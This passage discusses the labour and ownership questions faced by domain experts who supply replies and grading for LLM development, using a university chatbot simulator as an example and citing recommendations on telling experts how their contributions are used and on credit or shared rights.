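The university chatbot shows on a small scale how hourly pay can leave experts without continuing control over what developers do with their knowledge. The experts who typed replies to the simulator were paid and could work when they liked. One of them still found the questions so repetitive that two or three conversations were enough for a sitting, and was uneasy about handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might do part of the job. The developers soon used the experts' knowledge as a pattern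 for artificial conversations.

They were willing to accept this largely because they trusted the university, and they said they would have been less comfortable helping a business. A specialist who grades answers for an AI company has to decide without that trust, and even a good hourly rate doesn't guarantee work after the project ends. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* recommends telling experts exactly how a team will use their contributions, and considering licences, credit or shared rights for those whose knowledge has lasting value.

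Whether such work counts as deskilling in the 2022 study's sense depends more on the task than on the pay. A lawyer who helps write the grading criteria, and can say that a question makes no legal sense, has some part in the design. A lawyer who can only give a score from one to five against someone else's criteria is doing work as narrow as a field worker's, though better paid.
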